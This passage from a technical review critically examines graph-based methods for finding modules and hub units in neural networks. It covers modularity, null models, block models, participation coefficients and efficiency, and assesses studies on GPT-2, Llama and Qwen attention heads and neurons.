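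$$H = \sum_c \left[e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right]$$

where e_c is the number of edges in module c and n_c the number of nodes. Two of the cliques merge only if their one link exceeds 25γ. Any γ between 0.04 and 1 therefore keeps them separate and whole, however long the ring is. The researcher still has to choose γ, but can interpret it directly as the density that separates a module from its surroundings.

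### Many divisions with nearly the same Q

The 30 cliques in the ring can be grouped into adjacent pairs in two ways, starting from an odd or an even clique. These two divisions have exactly the same Q but no modules in common. Another 225 divisions, each with 14 pairs and two single cliques, have a Q only 0.0008 lower.

The partition Louvain returns depends on the order in which it visits the nodes. In early tests, Blondel and colleagues found that the order had little effect on Q. That is reassuring for a study that reports only Q, but not for one that also names the units in a module.

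### High modularity by chance

Random graphs also have divisions with a high Q, because the algorithm searches through so many possibilities. Reichardt and Bornholdt (2006), in *When are networks truly modular?*, give an approximation for a random graph with N nodes and density p:

$$Q_{random} \approx 0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

For a graph of 672 heads with no modular structure, Q is about 0.11 at 10% density and 0.37 at 1% density. A researcher can therefore more than triple Q just by raising the cut-off for edges.

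*The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports a Q of 0.283 for GPT-2. The same formula gives about 0.23 for a random graph with 133 nodes and 1,051 edges, so the reported value is only about 0.05 above chance. The comparison is rough because some of the 1,051 connections may join the same two heads, and fewer distinct edges would raise the chance level.

### Sweeping the resolution and combining runs

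The usual remedy for the resolution limit is to divide the graph at many values of γ and look for modules that persist over a wide range. In the ring, the 30 separate cliques give the highest Q from γ ≈ 1.4 up to about 31, so a sweep would reveal them even though γ = 1 does not. Modules in real graphs rarely persist so clearly. Reporting the whole sweep is better than choosing the γ whose modules are easiest to interpret.

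To deal with near-equal divisions, researchers run the algorithm many times and record how often each pair of nodes shares a module. They then cluster the nodes again using these frequencies. If the two pairings of the ring turn up equally often, nodes in the same clique share a module in every run, and nodes in neighbouring cliques share one in half the runs. Keeping only the pairs that share a module in more than half the runs recovers the 30 cliques.

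Repeated runs on one graph only test the algorithm. To find out whether the modules depend on the prompts, a researcher also has to rebuild the graph from different ones and compare the results.

### Stochastic block models

A stochastic block model takes a different approach and treats the division as a statistical model of the graph. It assumes that the chance of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups, and looks for the groups that make the observed graph most probable:

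$$\log P(A \mid g) = \sum_{i<j}\left[A_{ij}\log p_{g_i g_j} + (1-A_{ij})\log(1-p_{g_i g_j})\right]$$

A_ij is 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise, g_i is the group of node i, and p is the edge probability for a pair of groups.

For the eight-node graph, a single group with an edge probability of 13/28 gives a log probability of −19.3. Two groups, with an edge probability of 1 inside each and 1/16 between them, give −3.7. More groups always fit at least as well, so the method penalizes them. The penalty for assigning eight nodes to two groups is 8 log 2, or 5.5, and a common penalty for the two extra probabilities adds about 3.3. The improvement of 15.6 is larger than the total penalty of about 8.8, so the second group is justified. In a random graph, the improvement would usually be smaller than the penalty, and the method would return one group.

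Block models can also find groups whose members have few links to each other. In a graph of GPT-2's weights, heads in the same layer cannot connect to each other, but several may write to the same later heads. These heads share a role, but grouping them together does not raise the modularity score. A block model can group them by where their links go. The basic version tends to separate nodes by degree, so researchers normally use a version that allows for differences in degree within a group.

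### Null models

A null model shows what value of Q to expect when the structure of interest is missing. The researcher must divide the null graphs with the same algorithm and the same γ, because the search itself raises Q. Three kinds are common, and each rules out a different explanation for a high Q:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it rules out if the real Q is clearly higher |
|---|---|---|
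| Rewired graph | Each node's degree | Degrees and the algorithm's search as the only cause |
| Shuffled activations | Each unit's own activation values | Chance correlations in a limited sample |
| Untrained network | Architecture and input text | Structure that exists without training |

Comparing a correlation graph with rewired versions of itself is too lenient a test of modularity. If unit A correlates at 0.8 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C must be at least 0.28. Correlations therefore form triangles, which rewiring breaks up, so almost any correlation graph will look more modular than its rewired versions, whatever the units do. For graphs of weights, rewiring must preserve the layer structure, or it will create edges that the model could not contain.

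Shuffling each unit's activations independently across all tokens removes all correlations between units, including those that arise because units respond to the same position or topic. A real graph can therefore easily have a higher modularity Q than this null graph, even if its modules are only groups of units that respond to the same documents. Shuffling only within each document gives a stricter null, because each unit keeps its average activation for each document and the correlations due to topic remain. If the real graph's Q is still higher, topic alone cannot explain its modularity.

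An untrained network with random weights receives the same tokens at the same positions as the trained model, so its units can also correlate. Comparing the two networks shows which modules depend on training. But training also changes the sizes of the weights, which could cause a difference in Q. One of the first studies of modules in artificial networks controlled for this by shuffling the trained weights within each layer.

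### Clusters in the weights of image classifiers

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers as graphs, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as edge weights. They used the normalised cut rather than Q. This measure adds up the share of each cluster's edge weight that leads outside it, so lower values mean clearer clusters. In the eight-node graph, each of the two modules has 13 edge ends, one of which leads outside, so the normalised cut is 1/13 + 1/13, or 0.15.

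One study compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones and with networks whose trained weights had been shuffled. The trained networks typically had clearer clusters than the randomly initialised ones. They often had clearer clusters than the shuffled ones too, but less consistently, so the distribution of weight sizes, which shuffling preserves, probably explains some of the effect. The comparison did not link any cluster to a function.

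In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided the neurons of image classifiers into clusters, using either weights or correlations between activations. To test whether the clusters were functionally specialized, they compared them with random groups of neurons of the same size. They measured how much the network's performance depended on each group and how consistently its neurons responded to the same image features. The clusters tended to score higher on both measures, even when the division used only weights.

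This is reasonable evidence that dividing the graph can pick out neurons that belong together better than chance. The evidence linking these clusters to functions is much weaker. A cluster can matter more than a random group of neurons without having a task that a person could name, and a tendency across many clusters may not hold for a particular one.

### Communities of weight matrices in Llama

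Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, tried to connect graph communities in language models with human cognitive skills. They studied Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, three related models with about seven billion parameters each. Each node in their main graph is a whole weight matrix, which they call a module. Each layer has seven modules, four in attention and three in the MLP.

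To link matrices to skills, they went through 174 sets of multiple-choice questions:

1. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 which of 53 skills, such as working memory or empathy, each question requires, for up to 100 questions per dataset.
2. For each dataset, they removed the weights whose loss would matter least for its questions, and recorded what share of each matrix survived. They reduced these shares when the removal changed the model's accuracy.
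3. They multiplied the two tables to get a score for every skill and matrix.

The weight of the edge between matrices k and l then adds up the products of their scores over all skills:

$$P_{kl} = \sum_i B_{ik}\,B_{il}$$

where B_ik is the score of skill i for matrix k. A strong edge therefore means that both matrices keep many of their weights on datasets that need the same skills. It doesn't show that one affects the other or that they are active together.

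All the scores are zero or positive, so two matrices that survive well on every dataset get a strong edge even if neither specialises. Bhandari and colleagues thinned out the resulting dense graph, ran Louvain 100 times, and combined the results into a single set of modules.

They made a similar graph of the 53 skills and compared its communities with four categories from cognitive science: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. The communities did not match the categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, was between −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models at every level of pruning.

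The communities of matrices differed significantly in their skills, which the paper takes as evidence that each community has its own combination of skills. But the graph links matrices partly by the similarity of their skill scores, so some difference between communities is almost guaranteed. A better test would have used half of the datasets to find the communities and the other half to compare their skills.

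Most matrices had a participation coefficient (P) between 0.6 and 1.0. Bhandari and colleagues interpret this broad spread as a sign of diverse, well-integrated communities, but a graph with no modules could produce similar values. If every matrix spreads its links evenly over the graph and the communities are equal in size, P is 0.67 with three communities and 0.90 with ten. Without a null model, these values can't distinguish a graph with well-integrated modules from one with no modules.

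In the study's most informative test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on datasets chosen to match each community's skills. They trained only the community's matrices, only a random set of the same size, or all the matrices, and also evaluated the model without fine-tuning. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Training the matching community changed its weights the most but gave no higher accuracy than training the random set.

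Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills are distributed over the model. They compare this with the brains of birds and small mammals, where they say specialised regions depend heavily on one another. They also argue against choosing fixed groups of matrices for fine-tuning, since the communities offered no advantage.

The broader conclusion is less well supported. The random sets replaced each matrix with one of the same type only one or two layers away, so the test may show only that neighbouring layers are interchangeable. Fine-tuning also shows where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where it already performs it. The validation sets had 100 questions each, so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, which could hide a modest advantage.

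### Grouping neurons together with topics

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ULCMOD, which groups neurons by their activations instead of using a graph. The method starts from a table with one row per neuron and one column per prompt, where each entry is the neuron's average activation strength on that prompt relative to the neuron's own mean. It sorts the neurons and prompts into K groups at the same time, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its own group of prompts.

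The objective is the product of two terms:

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

U_k and S_k are the neurons and prompts in group k, and A_ij is the strength of neuron i on prompt j. The first term is the average strength within matching groups. The second term, B, is larger when the groups are similar in size. With 100 neurons and 100 prompts, two equal groups give B = 2,500, while splitting both the neurons and the prompts 90–10 gives 198. The algorithm moves each neuron in turn to the group that most increases the product of the two terms, then does the same for each prompt, and repeats until no neuron or prompt changes group.

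Yu and colleagues tested ULCMOD on three Qwen2.5 models, using 7,000 prompts from seven categories, including coding, mathematics and translation. ULCMOD scored higher on its objective than five standard clustering methods, as expected, since none of them was designed to maximise it. Predicting the category of new prompts from the average activity of each module is a fairer comparison. With ten modules in the largest model, a simple classifier using ULCMOD's modules was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best of the other methods and about 14% for guessing. With 15 modules, the figures were 82.4% for ULCMOD and 79.1% for the best alternative. ULCMOD's advantage is small, and standard clustering captures most of the same information.

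The balance term makes the modules almost equal in size. For the largest model, which has about 530,000 neurons, B is between 96% and 98% of its maximum at every K tested. A function that depends on 200 neurons cannot have its own module when each module holds about 53,000.

To name the modules, Yu and colleagues showed another language model the prompts that most activated each one. With five modules, the descriptions were roughly task and persona instructions, short queries, non-English text, creative writing and programming problems. Some of these describe kinds of prompt more than functions. The neurons in the module for direct queries were concentrated in the first two layers of the three-billion-parameter model, and those in the module for algorithmic programming were most numerous at layer 23. These results show where neurons respond to certain prompts, but not that the model needs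 those neurons to answer, because Yu and colleagues did not mask any modules.

### Networks that overlap

All the methods so far put each unit in one module, which is a problem if neurons take part in several functions. Independent component analysis allows overlap. Neuroscientists use it on brain scans, and Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied it to GPT-2 and two larger models. It treats the recorded activations as a mixture of hidden signals:

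$$X = AS$$

S contains signals that are as statistically independent as possible, and A contains the weight of each signal in each neuron. The neurons with large weights for the same signal form a functional network. A neuron can have large weights for several signals and so belong to several networks.

The "neurons" here are the entries of the vectors that the MLPs add to the residual stream. GPT-2 has 9,216 of them. The axes of these vectors are arbitrary, so which neurons belong to a network depends partly on the axes the model happens to use.

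Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news articles from the AGNews dataset by topic, found ten networks in the model, and masked them one at a time. Without masking, its accuracy was 0.8614.

| Network | Neurons masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0.8538 |
| 6 | 29 | 0.8500 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.8482 |
| 10 | 72 | 0.8471 |
| 4 | 29 | 0.8439 |
| 3 | 57 | 0.8391 |
| 8 | 55 | 0.7042 |
| 9 | 15 | 0.6753 |
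| 2 | 21 | 0.6643 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.5749 |

Masking the 37 neurons of network 1 lowered performance by less than one percentage point, while masking the 36 neurons of network 5 lowered it by almost 29. Six of the ten networks had little effect when masked. Networks found with this method therefore aren't always necessary for the task, and their size doesn't help predict whether they are.

The four large drops are still striking, because masking a random 15% of all neurons, about 1,380, only reduced accuracy to 0.8487. Masking all ten networks together reduced it to 0.5557, barely below the result for network 5 alone. The networks probably share many neurons, because their sizes add up to 366 but Liu and colleagues say the combined test masked under 2% of all neurons, or fewer than 185. A few shared neurons could cause most of the loss of accuracy.

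Those neurons may also matter for nearly everything the model does. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) found that disabling a few unusually large output dimensions badly damages BERT, an earlier language model, and the same could be happening here. In Qwen2.5-3B, masking ten networks reduced accuracy to zero on five of seven tasks, including a two-label task where guessing would score about 50%. The model had stopped producing usable answers, which is a general breakdown rather than the loss of a particular skill.

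Liu and colleagues tested whether the networks were stable by deriving ten template networks from 100 texts and looking for them in 100 other texts. They counted two networks as a match if more than a fifth of their combined neurons were in both. GPT-2 had many matches for most templates. In ChatGLM3-6B, 34 of the 40 combinations of template and text type had no matches, and the highest count was eight. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely and that short texts contain too little data to recover the networks. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that the largest model has stable networks.

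Better evidence of stability comes from using the networks to recognise related models. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, extracted 64 networks from each of two models, using the output of a transformer block instead of the MLP. They averaged each network's activity at every token of ten texts and correlated every network in one model with every network in the other. They then averaged each correlation over the texts and took the highest of the 4,096 as the score.

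Llama 2 and its chat version scored 0.95. Llemma, a version of Llama 2 trained on a further 700 billion tokens, scored 0.83 against the chat model, and models with half their parameters pruned scored at least 0.50. Different sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.46 and 0.54, while pairs of unrelated models scored between 0.17 and 0.38. Some pattern of activity therefore survives extensive retraining, and similar patterns appear in models of different sizes from the same family.

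The score uses only the best match, so it is evidence that at least one network persists, but the other 63 could have changed completely. Even unrelated models get a positive score, partly because the best of 4,096 correlations will be well above zero by chance. A network can also keep the same activity in every version of a model without contributing to any behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

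## Ranking units by participation coefficient

Once a graph is divided into modules, researchers can rank its units by participation coefficient, P. Units whose connections stay in one module rank lowest, and those with connections spread over several rank highest. *The global communication pathways of the human brain transcend the cortical-subcortical-cerebellar division* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, which is that locally connected units should have specialised functions, while hubs with high participation should have several functions because they have access to a wider range of information.

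Units at either end of the ranking could matter for factual recall. A head with a low P might belong to a group that retrieves facts about countries, so that removing it would impair the model's recall of capitals and little else. A head with a high P might carry "Finland" to the end of the prompt, where many other units use it, so removing the head would probably impair other behaviours too.

Units with few connections can also end up at either extreme. A unit with one edge always has a P of 0, and a unit with no edges gets 0 or 1 depending on the software. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), which includes a study of networks in the mouse cortex, warns that estimates of P are unreliable for nodes with fewer than seven edges.

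### A graph of query vectors

Huang and colleagues appear to have produced the only study from 2025 or 2026 that ranks the units of an artificial network by P. Their units are attention heads. They gave each model 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a set of abstract puzzles with hidden rules. Half came from Level 1, on the attributes of objects, and half from Level 2, on spatial reasoning. For each question, they averaged a head's query vector over the tokens of the model's answer. They then kept the directions that explained 99% of the variance in each head's vectors and computed the canonical correlations, ρ, between every pair of heads. The similarity of heads i and j is a sum over these correlations:

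$$S_{ij} = \sum_{q=1}^{r}\operatorname{atanh}(\rho_q)$$

The atanh function gives extra weight to strong correlations, turning 0.5 into 0.55 and 0.99 into 2.65. The graph keeps the most similar quarter of pairs.

The similarity S is a sum, so it grows with the number of correlations, r, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Two heads with 10 directions each, all correlated at 0.99, have a similarity of 26. With only 400 questions, two unrelated heads with 100 directions each would reach about 52 by chance, so the graph would link the unrelated pair first. A head's number of edges may therefore depend heavily on how many dimensions its queries use.

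### The small-world index

Before looking at single heads, Huang and colleagues measured the whole graph with a small-world index:

$$SWI = \frac{C}{C_{rand}}\cdot\frac{E}{E_{rand}}$$

C is the average clustering coefficient and E is global efficiency, which replaces the average distance in the older index σ. The random graphs keep each head's degree. The table compares the index with the model's average per-token loss on the correct answers, where lower loss is better.

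| Model | Loss, Level 1 | Index, Level 1 | Loss, Level 2 | Index, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.082 | 1.82 | 0.241 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.095 | 1.59 | 0.281 | 1.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 1.38 | 0.299 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.114 | 1.22 | 0.340 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.138 | 1.19 | 0.341 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.169 | 0.92 | 0.580 | 0.93 |

The model with the lower loss always has the higher index, but ranking the models by size gives the same order, so with only six models we cannot separate the effect of small-world structure from everything else that changes with size. For Level 1, the standard deviations of the index over three seeds (0.19 to 0.49) are also larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models.

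Comparing checkpoints of a single model keeps model size constant. Over seven checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the Level 1 loss fell from 0.51 to 0.14 while the index rose from 0.68 to 1.01. However, any quantity that rises steadily during training would show the same association, and the changes don't coincide well. The loss nearly halved between steps 30,000 and 65,000, while the index rose by only 0.01. The index then rose by 0.14 between steps 71,000 and 113,000, while the loss fell by only 0.01.

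The high values are also weak evidence of integration. At 25% density, a quarter of the node pairs are one step apart and the rest are at least two steps apart, so global efficiency cannot exceed 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625. A random graph of this size reaches that maximum unless its edges are very unevenly spread, so an index of 1.8 must come almost entirely from clustering. The Level 1 index was below 1 in six of the seven Pythia checkpoints, so those graphs are not small-world by the usual standard.

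Huang and colleagues chose the index because earlier brain research had linked small-world organisation to intelligence, but that link is uncertain. PsyPost's *global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* describes later research in which global efficiency did not predict intelligence, although measures of single brain regions retained 36–39% of the predictive power of the full set of connections. That research covered only the resting brain, and efficiency might matter more while people solve problems.

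### Core and bridge scores

To describe single heads, Huang and colleagues divided the graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm. They then gave each head a core score, the share of its edge weight inside its own community:

$$\mathrm{Core}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in C(i)} S_{ij}}{\sum_j S_{ij} + \varepsilon}$$

Here C(i) is the head's community and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The bridge score is the weighted version of P, with the same ε added to the head's total weight.

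They estimated importance separately, by multiplying each head's output by a number g and computing how fast the loss changes as g moves away from 1. The absolute value of this rate, averaged over examples, is the head's importance. They compared the top quarter of heads in Llama-3.2-3B with the rest on DRE-Bench. A low bridge score was one at or below the median, and a high core score was one above it. The model has 672 heads, which gives these counts:

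| | Most important 168 heads | Other 504 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Low bridge score | 89.3% (150 heads) | 36.9% (186 heads) |
| High core score | 49.4% (83 heads) | 23.8% (120 heads) |

The important heads thus tended to connect within one community. Brain lesion studies would suggest the opposite, since they associate the most widespread damage with connector hubs.

The two rows are not independent evidence. A head with a core score of 0.9 must have a bridge score between 0.18 and 0.19, however it distributes its remaining weight. The comparison also covers only one model and one dataset, and its very small p-values were calculated as if the heads were independent observations, but heads in the same layer may not be independent.

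The importance scores are only estimates. If the loss is (1 − g)², its slope at g = 1 is zero, so the head appears unimportant, yet removing the head by setting g to 0 raises the loss by 1. Because the scores use absolute values, a head that makes the answers worse can also score as high as one that improves them. Ablating each of the 672 heads in turn would resolve both problems for single heads and would not take much compute.

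### Ties and heads without edges

Exactly half of the model's heads (336) have low bridge scores, as expected from a split at the median. But only 203 heads (30%) have high core scores. If the threshold was the median, at least 134 heads must have exactly the same core score.

Heads without edges can't explain this count, even though they would all have a core score of zero. The graph has 56,364 edges, and connecting that many pairs takes at least 337 heads, so at most 335 heads can have no edges. That is too few to bring the median down to zero. The appendix mentions neither ties nor isolated heads. Perhaps the researchers used a different threshold from the one they describe. Until they explain the count, the core scores are weaker evidence than the bridge scores.

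Heads without edges could still have affected the bridge scores. The formula gives them a score of 1, the highest possible, so the table would count them as bridges even though they connect nothing. Of the 504 less important heads, 318 have high bridge scores. If 200 of these had no edges, excluding them would raise the share of less important heads with low bridge scores from 36.9% to 61% at the same threshold. Heads without edges would then account for much of the gap between 36.9% and 89.3%.

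### Depth and general importance

Depth could produce the same association if important heads and heads with low P tend to occupy the same layers. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimated the importance of every head in TinyLlama, a 22-layer model, on 500 mathematics problems. The most important heads clustered in layers 8 to 16. P may also depend on depth, because adjacent layers receive similar vectors from the residual stream, so their heads may correlate and form communities of neighbouring layers. A head near the boundary between two such communities would have a higher P than one in the middle of a community.

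Depth could explain the whole difference in bridge scores only if its effect were very strong. For example, half of the layers could contain 94% of the important heads, with low bridge scores for 94% of the heads in those layers and 6% of the heads elsewhere. The shares would then match those in the table even if bridge scores and importance were unrelated within each half. This pattern seems unlikely, so depth probably explains only part of the difference. Comparing heads within each layer would show how much it explains.

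Even a real association between low P and importance would not show which heads produce a particular behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined the same model, Llama-3.2-3B, and found three heads in the circuits for all six tasks it tested. One is an attention sink, which sends much of its attention to a token with little relevant content, such as the start of the text. Another attends to different content in each task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in a task about people. A ranking by importance on any one task could include such heads, although none is specific to that task.

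### The pruning test

Huang and colleagues tested their hypothesis by pruning, which sets a fixed share of a model's weights to zero. If heads with low bridge scores and high core scores matter most, protecting them should preserve more of the model's performance. Their method, Small-World Allocation (SWA), gives each head a pruning priority:

$$p_i = \tilde{B}_i\,(1 - \tilde{C}_i)$$

The symbols with tildes are the head's percentile ranks for bridge and core scores. A head at the 90th percentile for bridge and the 20th for core has a priority of 0.72, while one at the 10th and 80th has a priority of 0.02. The average priority in a layer determines how many weights the layer loses, including those in its MLP. Each head's priority then determines its share of the weights removed from the layer's heads.

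Existing pruning methods choose the individual weights to remove. Wanda removes weights that are small or receive weak inputs, while SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. The comparison includes uniform pruning and two other ways to divide the pruning among layers: FARMS, which uses statistics of the weight matrices, and ATP, which uses only depth and prunes later layers more. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B after pruning 70% of its weights. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

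| Allocation | Perplexity with Wanda | Perplexity with SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 71.10 | 30.05 |
| FARMS | 65.46 | 25.13 |
| ATP | 57.31 | 28.93 |
| SWA, layer scores only | 58.29 | 30.31 |
| SWA, head scores only | 97.55 | 40.07 |
| SWA, both | 52.56 | 20.10 |

The full method did best here, and Huang and colleagues report the same result for all six models at both 50% and 70% sparsity. This is better evidence than the original comparison of heads, because the hypothesis came from only one of the six models.

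When the pruning method is Wanda, the gains depend mostly on the choice of layers. Compared with the full method, using only layer scores raised perplexity by 5.7 points, while using only head scores raised it by 45. Layer scores alone achieved about 70% of the improvement over uniform pruning, but did no better than ATP, which doesn't use a graph. The layer scores could mainly be an indirect measure of depth.

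Head scores alone did worse than uniform pruning with both Wanda and SparseGPT. If the heads with low P most needed protection, protecting them should help even when every layer loses the same share of weights. Combining head scores with layer scores did reduce perplexity, especially with SparseGPT, where neither kind of score helped on its own. Huang and colleagues conclude that layer scores provide the main signal and head scores refine it. That fits the Wanda results but does not explain why the SparseGPT gain requires both.

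Part of the benefit may also come from isolated heads. They have the highest bridge score and the lowest core score, so SWA prunes them most. If these heads use few dimensions and contribute little, a ranking by number of edges would also select them. Shuffling the scores within each layer before pruning would test whether the ranking of heads matters, and reversing the ranking would test whether its direction matters.

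Most of the evaluation concerns general language ability. The exception is six grid-transformation tasks for Qwen3-8B, pruned by half with SparseGPT. On one task, SWA reduced the share of answers with the wrong grid shape from 34.3% to 28.7%, compared with 32.7% for ATP and 6.1% for the unpruned model. This is limited evidence about reasoning because a grid with the right shape can still contain the wrong answer.

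Huang and colleagues also built graphs from mathematics problems, science questions and a broad knowledge test. For Llama-3.2-3B pruned to 70% sparsity with SparseGPT, the resulting perplexities were all between 49.0 and 50.5, compared with 70.7 for uniform pruning. This suggests that the useful part of the scores hardly depends on what the model is doing, which is an advantage for pruning but less encouraging for locating a behaviour.

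### Other ways of finding hubs

Other recent studies look for prominent units without ranking them by P. Bhandari and colleagues describe weight matrices with P and within-module degree but do not use P to choose which matrices to remove. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) ranks GPT-2's heads by the strength of their incoming and outgoing connections, computed from the weights. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, identify hubs and communities among the sparse features of Gemma 3 and report that both are interpretable.

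*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* ranks neurons by average degree and selects the top 50, nearly 40 of which remained hubs on every input. Disabling high-degree neurons reduced accuracy by at least 20%, while disabling random neurons reduced it by less than 1%. Disabling the most active neurons also reduced accuracy by at least 20%, although high-degree neurons appear to have mattered far more in the largest model (14 billion parameters). A ranking by P therefore needs to outperform rankings by degree and by activation size, as well as random selection.

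### Controls for a ranking by P

The most useful control is to compare units with the same degree in the same layer. *Gendered Structural Roles in Indian Epics* (Evans, 2026) shows how much such a control can change a result. In character networks from two Sanskrit epics, removing central male characters did much more damage than removing central female ones, but little difference remained once Evans accounted for the characters' positions in the network. Similarly, heads with low P might appear important only because they have more connections.

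Llama-3.2-3B has only 24 heads per layer, so few heads in a layer would match exactly in degree. A researcher could instead sort each layer's heads into a few groups by degree and shuffle the values of P within each group many times. If the shuffled values often produce as large a difference between important and unimportant heads as the real values do, P adds nothing beyond degree and layer. The test should exclude heads without edges, and its conclusion should not depend on heads with only a few edges.

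The normalised P of Pedersen and colleagues would show whether module size explains the result. If most of the important heads were in the largest community, they could have low P for that reason alone. Dividing by module size is a simpler correction, but it can introduce a different problem. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* defines a size-corrected coefficient as

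$$P^{size}_i = 1 - \sum_{h=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_h}\left(\frac{s_{ih}}{s_i}\right)^2$$

where N_h is the number of nodes in module h, s_ih is the weight of node i's links to that module, and s_i is the node's total weight. If a node's links to each module all have about the same weight, this is approximately

$$P^{size}_i \approx 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}{s_i^2}$$

where w_ij is the weight of the link between nodes i and j. The modules have disappeared from the formula. What remains is a measure of how evenly the node's weight is spread over individual nodes. For a node with k links of equal weight, it is simply 1 − 1/k, which ranks nodes by degree. Anyone using this correction should calculate the second expression too, and check that the two rankings differ.

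The ranking should also hold when the partition changes. Louvain can return different communities for the same graph, and Huang and colleagues do not report repeating their partition. Pedersen and colleagues averaged each node's P over 1,000 Louvain runs for their airport network. Repeating one algorithm is not always enough, because another may divide the graph differently. Evans found that the women in one epic participated more across communities than the women in the other, but limits this finding to selected partitions from a single algorithm. For a similar reason, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* does not base its main claims on graph properties, which depend on how the researcher builds the graph.

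Baum and colleagues provide a good model for such checks. They controlled for total connection strength, and average P still declined with age when they used 463 brain regions instead of 234 and when they tried two other measures of connection strength. A list of individual heads needs at least as many checks, and the researcher should report how many heads remain near the top or bottom after each change.

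## What efficiency and whole-network measures add

The participation coefficient uses only a unit's direct links. Efficiency also uses paths of several steps, so in principle it can show whether other routes remain when a unit is missing.

### Local efficiency and backup routes

*Cluster structure of functional networks estimated from high-resolution EEG data* (2008) treats local efficiency as a measure of fault tolerance. By the same reasoning, an attention head with high local efficiency should be safe to remove from a language model, because its neighbours stay connected without it. If its local efficiency is low, the head might be the only link between its neighbours.

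Local efficiency can miss a backup, though. Suppose two heads, A and B, both carry "Finland" from a unit that detects the country to a unit that produces the answer. If edges represent causal influence, A's only neighbours are the detecting unit and the answering unit. No edge joins those two, so A has a local efficiency of 0. The formula ignores B, which does the same job, because B is not a neighbour of A. In a correlation graph, A and B would share an edge because they are active on the same prompts, and A's local efficiency would be at least 0.83. A safer test is to remove A and check whether the remaining graph still has a path from the detecting unit to the answering unit.

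No published study appears to select the units of an artificial network by local efficiency. The closest work uses other measures of a unit's position in the network, such as degree or the participation coefficient. *Effective Fine-Tuning with Eigenvector Centrality Based Pruning* (2025) links neurons with similar weights and removes those with low eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for nodes with strong links to other well-connected nodes. That choice is debatable, because a neuron that resembles many others may be the easiest to replace. It is therefore unclear whether local efficiency would find important units or redundant ones.

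There is also reason to doubt that it would, because local efficiency assumes that the rest of the graph stays the same when a node disappears. In a transformer, the remaining units receive different inputs and may compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that each ablation therefore leaves a different graph. In three of the four models it tested, keeping a larger part of the graph behind a prediction preserved that prediction less often than keeping a smaller part.

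*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests redundancy directly. It measures the effect of removing a unit from the intact model, then measures it again after removing the main units for a behaviour. Removing a backup unit has little effect the first time and a large effect the second. Testing all 672 heads of Gemma-2-9B would take 1,346 evaluations of the test prompts, so a graph measure is hardly needed to narrow the search over heads, though it might be for neurons.

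### Global efficiency and single units

Global efficiency is one number for the whole graph, but a researcher can rank units by how much removing each one changes it. In the eight-node graph, removing node 4 lowers efficiency from 0.679 to 0.429. Removing node 1 raises it slightly, to 0.690, because node 1 was far from most of the other group. This ranking depends on routes through the whole graph, so it would show that head B can replace head A.

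The calculation is practical for heads but not for neurons. According to *Network-based brain computer interfaces* (2020), the number of steps grows as N(N + L) for N nodes and L edges. Before any nodes are removed, that is about 16 million steps for Gemma's heads at 10% density and about 10¹⁵ for its neurons at 1% density.

Changes in global efficiency can also be trivial, because removing edges tends to lower efficiency and raise modularity wherever the edges lie, just as raising the cut-off does. *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) pruned image classifiers for chest X-rays in three ways, found that modularity rose while global efficiency fell, and described this as a trade-off between segregation and efficiency. Removing the same number of edges at random would show how much of the change depends on which edges were removed.

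### Paths on a correlation graph

A path in a correlation graph does not necessarily transmit information. Suppose A and C are independent units with equal variance, and B is their sum. B correlates with each of them at 0.71, so the graph contains the path A–B–C, which places A and C two steps apart even though neither carries any information about the other.

Strong correlations cause the opposite problem, since two of them can force a third:

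$$r_{AC} \geq r_{AB}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

If unit B has a correlation of 0.9 with both A and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. At a cut-off of 0.6, A and C therefore share an edge, and B's local efficiency is 1 if they are its only neighbours. This follows from the arithmetic of correlation and does not show that A or C could replace B.

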